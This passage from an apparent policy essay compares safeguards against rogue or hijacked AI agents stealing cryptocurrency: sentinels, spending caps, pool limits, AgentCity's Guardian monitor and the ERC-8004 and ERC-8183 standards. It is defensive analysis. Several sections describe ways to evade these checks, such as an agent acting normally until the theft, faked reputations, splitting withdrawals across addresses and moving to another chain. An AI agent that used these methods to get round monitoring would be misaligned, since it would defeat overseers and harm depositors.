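Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Each valid act would carry a digital certificate that anyone could use to trace the act to the human owners. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin" identity.

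"Thick" identity is the harder question of which copies and helper programs count as a single agent. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to settle this themselves, because AI managers need money and computing power to achieve their goals and so would share control only with systems that had the same goals. The risk of losing those resources in a lawsuit would also give them a reason to be careful.

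An A-corp set up by the authority to run the sentinel would do little for the remittance company. The company already knows who the authority is, and it might be able to claim only what the A-corp owned, which the authority could keep small. A lawsuit would also be a weak threat if the government replaced whatever the A-corp lost. Hu and Rong object that A-corps give people someone to address without restoring control of the system, and that the owners could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they cannot alter.

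The proposal would be more useful on the remittance company's side. If the company's agent had carried a certificate, the sentinel could have checked that the forty transfers came from a registered business with a known owner. A thief could register too, but would have to give somebody's name.

### Remedies that might have saved the company

Automatic expiry would have ended the freeze after an hour if the official had not extended it. An expiry rule therefore also needs a rule on extensions. For example, it could require the official to give written reasons and a judge to approve any hold longer than 48 hours. Under such a rule, the company would probably have paid its customers on the third day and survived, though it would still have lost the $500,000.

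A fast appeal could have freed the money even sooner. An independent tribunal could hear the company by video within a day. The authority should have to justify the freeze, because MiDAS and Robodebt did much of their damage by making people disprove automated guesses. Thieves would appeal too, partly to learn what had given them away, so the tribunal might sometimes have to examine evidence in private, which would make the freeze harder for a lawful company to contest.

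A named official should be senior enough to suspend the whole sentinel and hire more reviewers. Naming the person on duty would only formalise the moral crumple zone. ITWeb quotes technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck as arguing that only serious consequences "like jail time" will restrain AI companies. But an official who faced prison for an honest mistake would probably release every hold, including the justified ones. Criminal penalties therefore make more sense for hiding an error than for making one.

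Published logs would show how often the authority reverses itself and why, unlike Tether's 3.6% figure. But the authority should publish the address only after it has confirmed the hold. Otherwise, banks and customers might abandon a lawful company over a suspicion that lasted an hour.

None of these remedies would replace the $8.5 million, so the authority would also need a compensation fund. If five of its 500 holds a year are wrong and each costs the victim $200,000 on average, the fund needs $1 million a year. One failure like the remittance company's would use up eight and a half years of contributions, so the fund would need insurance or a government guarantee. The fund could pay foreign companies without a change to state immunity, because the government would have agreed in advance to pay. The tribunal should decide who qualifies, since an authority that paid out of its own budget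 would have a reason to deny its mistakes.

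## Would other safeguards do the job with less risk?

Other safeguards would often do the job with less risk when the threat is theft from a smart contract. For example, a contract can limit how much money leaves in an hour, regardless of who is taking it or why. In the invented theft from the lending program, such a limit would save far more than a sentinel could. But somebody has to build it in before the theft, and it doesn't protect people who send their money to a rogue agent themselves.

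### Controls that an owner installs

An owner can keep an agent's money in a smart contract and give the agent a key with restricted powers. The contract then checks every payment before it leaves. Under a daily cap of $C$, a payment of $x$ goes through only if

$$s + x \leq C,$$

where $s$ is what the agent has spent in the past 24 hours. The owner keeps a second key that can change the cap.

With a daily cap of $500, Lobstar Wilde could not have sent away $450,000 by mistake, and AIxbt's attacker would have received at most $500 instead of $100,000. The cap applies whether the agent made a mistake or someone tricked it. An unnoticed attacker could still take $500 a day, or $15,000 in a month.

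A cap in dollars also needs a price for each token, and the price of a rarely traded token is easy to manipulate. The contract has to count permissions as well as payments towards the cap, because an agent that authorises someone else to move its tokens has in effect spent them.

For payments above a set threshold, the contract can require a person's signature as well as the agent's. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and 1% of them exceed the threshold, the co-signer has a manageable ten to review each day. The Bybit signers approved a theft because their screens showed a routine transfer, so a co-signer needs a separate device that decodes the transaction independently.

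Companies can also install kill switches for their own agents. OpenAI's Control Room is one, and Holistic AI sells software that intervenes against a customer's agents. Official guidance also tends to apply to companies that run their own agents. The AI risk guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore released for consultation in November 2025 cover AI agents but are addressed to financial institutions.

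None of these safeguards restrains a thief who builds an agent to steal, since the thief won't install them. A spending cap might not even stop a hijacked lawful agent from robbing the lending program, because the attack spends only nearly worthless tokens. The owner would also have to restrict which contracts the wallet can call.

### Limits where the money is kept

The lending program could protect itself. Suppose its contract lets no more than $2 million leave in any hour, whoever asks. A transaction for $40 million would fail, so the agent would have to take $2 million at a time until someone paused the contract. If $L$ is the limit, $w$ the length of the period and $t$ the time until the pause, the agent can take at most

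$$L\left(1 + \left\lfloor \frac{t}{w} \right\rfloor\right),$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Radiant Capital's council took almost two hours to pause its service in 2024. At that speed, the lending program would lose $4 million. If nobody noticed for seven and a half hours, it would lose $16 million.

The limit also weakens the argument for acting without human review. An official who needs five minutes to read an alert could still save $38 million, because the agent would have to wait an hour before taking another $2 million.

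The Ronin bridge, which moves cryptocurrency between two blockchains, had a limit of this kind in August 2024, when a faulty update let outsiders withdraw money that wasn't theirs. They took about $12 million of the more than $850 million in the bridge, the most it allowed in a single transaction. They were friendly hackers and returned the money. Two years earlier, thieves had taken over $600 million from the same bridge, and its operators did not notice for six days.

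This protection also makes lawful users wait. If every depositor wanted to leave the lending program at once, the last of the $40 million would come out 19 hours after the first. Someone who needed the money that night to save collateral elsewhere could lose that collateral, much as the remittance company did. A higher limit would make this rarer but would let a thief take more.

With a delay, the contract could pay out the first $1 million a day immediately and hold any further withdrawals for 24 hours, during which a named group could cancel them. The $1 million limit has to apply to the whole pool, because if it applied to each address, the agent could create 40 addresses and take $1 million through each.

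A delay helps only if someone reviews the pending changes. In April 2022, a thief posted a malicious proposal to Beanstalk, a stablecoin project whose token holders could change its contracts by vote. The thief waited the required day, then used a flash loan to get enough votes to pass it. The project lost about $182 million, although anyone could have read the proposal during that day.

### Freezing whatever looks unusual

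A fixed threshold can also apply to behaviour. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy of AI agents. The agents write the rules for their work as smart contracts, ordinary software carries out the rules, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a registered human owner, who puts up money that the system can confiscate.

A module called the Guardian compares each agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. It turns a record of this behaviour into a list of numbers and measures how far it is from the agent's usual list, using two models from separate providers. If the distance is more than two standard deviations above normal, the Guardian automatically freezes the agent's work. People set the threshold, and a panel of at least five decides whether to lift the freeze.

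This takes less judgement than a sentinel needs, but it could still produce many false positives. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary tasks would be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so 1,000 ordinary tasks would cause about 23 freezes. Requiring both models to flag a task would reduce that number, though they would probably flag many of the same ordinary tasks. An agent built to steal might also behave normally until the day of the theft.

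The Guardian checks a task after the agent has carried it out and before the system pays for it, so it protects the payment but not money that the agent has already sent elsewhere. AgentCity also limits an agent to 40 tool calls and 120 messages, but those limits wouldn't prevent the theft from the lending program, which takes a single transaction.

The threat of losing the deposit might deter some owners. Ruan and Zhang give the condition as

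$$P \times s \times f > G,$$

where $P$ is the chance of detection, $s$ the deposit, $f$ the share of it that the system confiscates, and $G$ the gain from cheating. With an 80% chance of detection and full confiscation, deterring a $40 million theft would take a deposit of more than $50 million. Few honest owners could afford that. A hijacker wouldn't care, because the deposit belongs to the agent's owner.

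Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment with 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial, but they leave full testing against attackers to a later paper. They also exclude outside attackers with no registered identity, the group a sentinel is meant to deal with.

### Rules that an agent cannot break

Hu and Rong argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that an order to an agent or its owner works only if an identifiable party receives it, others can see whether that party obeys, the authority has jurisdiction over that party, and obeying changes what the system does. Licences and safety checks before launch depend on the same conditions as fines, so regulating earlier doesn't solve the problem.

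Hu and Rong would therefore put the rule into the system that the agent uses. They compare it to a road's median barrier, which works whether or not a driver knows the traffic laws. A transaction that breaks the rule fails, and nobody has to find the agent afterwards. The lending program's hourly limit is a small example.

Their argument is weaker against a sentinel than against ordinary regulation, because a sentinel doesn't rely on the agent or its owner to obey either. It acts through the token's issuer or the host. The difference is that a protocol's designers decide in advance which actions are possible, while a sentinel judges each case as it happens. The designers have more time to think, but they may not foresee what agents will do and may find the code hard to change later.

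The designers also gain power. Hu and Rong point out that governments can still give orders to the makers of secure processors, the maintainers of blockchain software and the bodies that certify hardware. There are far fewer of them than agents, and they are easier to find. But they are often less accountable to the public than a regulator is, so Hu and Rong set four conditions for governing through protocols.

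Legitimacy means that whoever sets the rules has a recognised right to do so. Votes by token holders are a doubtful basis for this right, because they favour the rich, attract low turnout and exclude everyone without tokens. Contestability means that people must be able to challenge and change a rule, for example through an upgrade procedure or an expiry date. Transparency requires open code and a readable account of the protocol's values and trade-offs. Non-domination means that no designer, large token holder or powerful operator can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

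A parliament could authorise a sentinel, which would make its legitimacy easier to establish. Transparency would be harder, because publishing the sentinel's detection rules would help agents evade them. Publishing a limit of $2 million an hour does little harm, because a thief who knows the limit still can't exceed it.

### Two standards for agents

Two Ethereum standards show what such rules might look like. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries that would help people and agents choose whom to deal with.

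The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry stores the scores, from 0 to 100, that clients give the agent. The validation registry records the results of independent checks, such as a validator rerunning the agent's work or verifying a cryptographic proof.

A thief could get a good score in several ways. In the fuller specification published by Ethereum, an agent authorises each client that may review it, but one person can pose as many clients. According to the specification, such fake reviews remain possible. Each identity is also a transferable token, so a thief could presumably buy an agent with a good record. The registry can show that a description belongs to a particular agent, but it cannot guarantee that the agent is harmless.

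The registries have been running on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, according to OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* By 9 June, agents with more activity on the blockchain tended to have better reputations, even after adjustment. OB-David doesn't claim that the activity caused the better reputations. If it does help, a patient thief can generate activity to build a good reputation.

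The launch doesn't establish ERC-8004's formal status, because developers can deploy contracts while a standard is still a draft. A version of the proposal still online in April 2026 was labeled a draft. The proposal may have advanced since, given that *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) is final and defines security checks for agents registered under ERC-8004.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract that holds a client's payment while an agent does a job. At the start, the client names an evaluator, which can be a person, a program or the client itself. When the agent submits its work, the evaluator either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does nothing before a deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

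The client can add conditions, such as refusing to fund an agent with a poor ERC-8004 score. In May 2026, Hu and Rong described the standard as a draft under community review. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one developer welcomed what they believed was its first use outside testing.

The contract protects the fee well, but not necessarily the money that the agent needs for the job. Crapis and colleagues give the example of a client who hires an agent to exchange tokens. The client puts the agent's fee in escrow, but an add-on sends the tokens straight to the agent. If the fee is $500 and the agent disappears with $100,000 in tokens, the client gets back only the $500.

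Neither standard makes an agent register before it uses the rest of Ethereum. The lending program could refuse unregistered agents, and *ERC-8273* (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for contracts to require approval before an agent acts. But the program can't distinguish an unregistered agent from a person. To keep such agents out, it would have to require registration or approval from every borrower, and many people use these services because they require neither.

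### Moving to another chain

Hu and Rong raise the main objection to their own proposal: agents can leave for more permissive blockchains, much as Bitcoin miners left China when it banned mining in 2021. They reply that governments can deal more easily with a small number of blockchain developers than with countless anonymous agents. That may be too hopeful, since a single popular network that refused to adopt the rules would give agents somewhere to go.

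But moving doesn't always help the agent. If the $40 million is on Ethereum, the agent has to use the lending program's contract there to steal it, and the hourly limit applies wherever the agent came from. Moving does let it escape rules about registration, reputation or hosting, because those apply to the agent, not the money.

### The same theft under each safeguard

The table applies each safeguard to two cases in which an agent steals $40 million in one transaction. In the first, a thief built the agent and did not register it anywhere. In the second, someone hijacked a lawful agent whose owner uses the safeguard. When the safeguard is one of the two limits on the pool, it is installed in the lending program in both cases.

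| Safeguard | Loss to an unregistered agent | Loss to a hijacked lawful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet spending cap | $40 million | $40 million, unless the wallet can't call the lending program |
| Human co-signature | $40 million | Nothing if the co-signer refuses; otherwise $40 million |
| Owner's kill switch | $40 million | $40 million, because the theft is over first |
| Guardian | $40 million | $40 million, unless an earlier task triggered a freeze |
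| ERC-8004 registration | $40 million | $40 million, unless the pool rejects the agent's score |
| ERC-8183 escrow | $40 million | $40 million, because a loan isn't a paid job |
| Pool limit of $2 million an hour | $4 million with a pause in just under two hours | The same |
| Pool delay above $1 million a day | $1 million if someone cancels the rest; otherwise $40 million | The same |
| Sentinel, with no limit on the pool | $40 million, less whatever an issuer freezes in time | The same |

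Only the two limits on the pool reliably reduce the first loss, and they need no information about the agent. They would also make a sentinel less dangerous. If no more than $4 million is likely to escape, the regulator could cap the sentinel's holds at $4 million instead of $40 million, so a thief who tricked it could freeze less of other people's money.

### The case left for a sentinel

The limits on the pool are the only safeguard in the table that applies to an agent that never entered a protected system and has no principal anyone can reach. Many existing pools can't add those limits, because nobody can replace their code. Depositors can move their money to contracts that have limits, and developers can build limits into new contracts, so this gap may shrink.

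A sentinel would help with the remaining contracts only if the stolen money was in a form that someone could still freeze.

Fraud against individuals is a better case for a sentinel. Suppose an unregistered agent poses as a bank's support staff and persuades thousands of people to send it stablecoins. The victims sign the payments themselves, perhaps within their own spending caps, and no pool loses anything. A sentinel could trace the payments to the agent's address and ask the issuer to hold the tokens there. If the agent lets the money build up for days, an official has time to approve the request before it is sent. The sentinel would need to act without review only if the agent exchanged each payment within minutes, and then a short hold would be enough.
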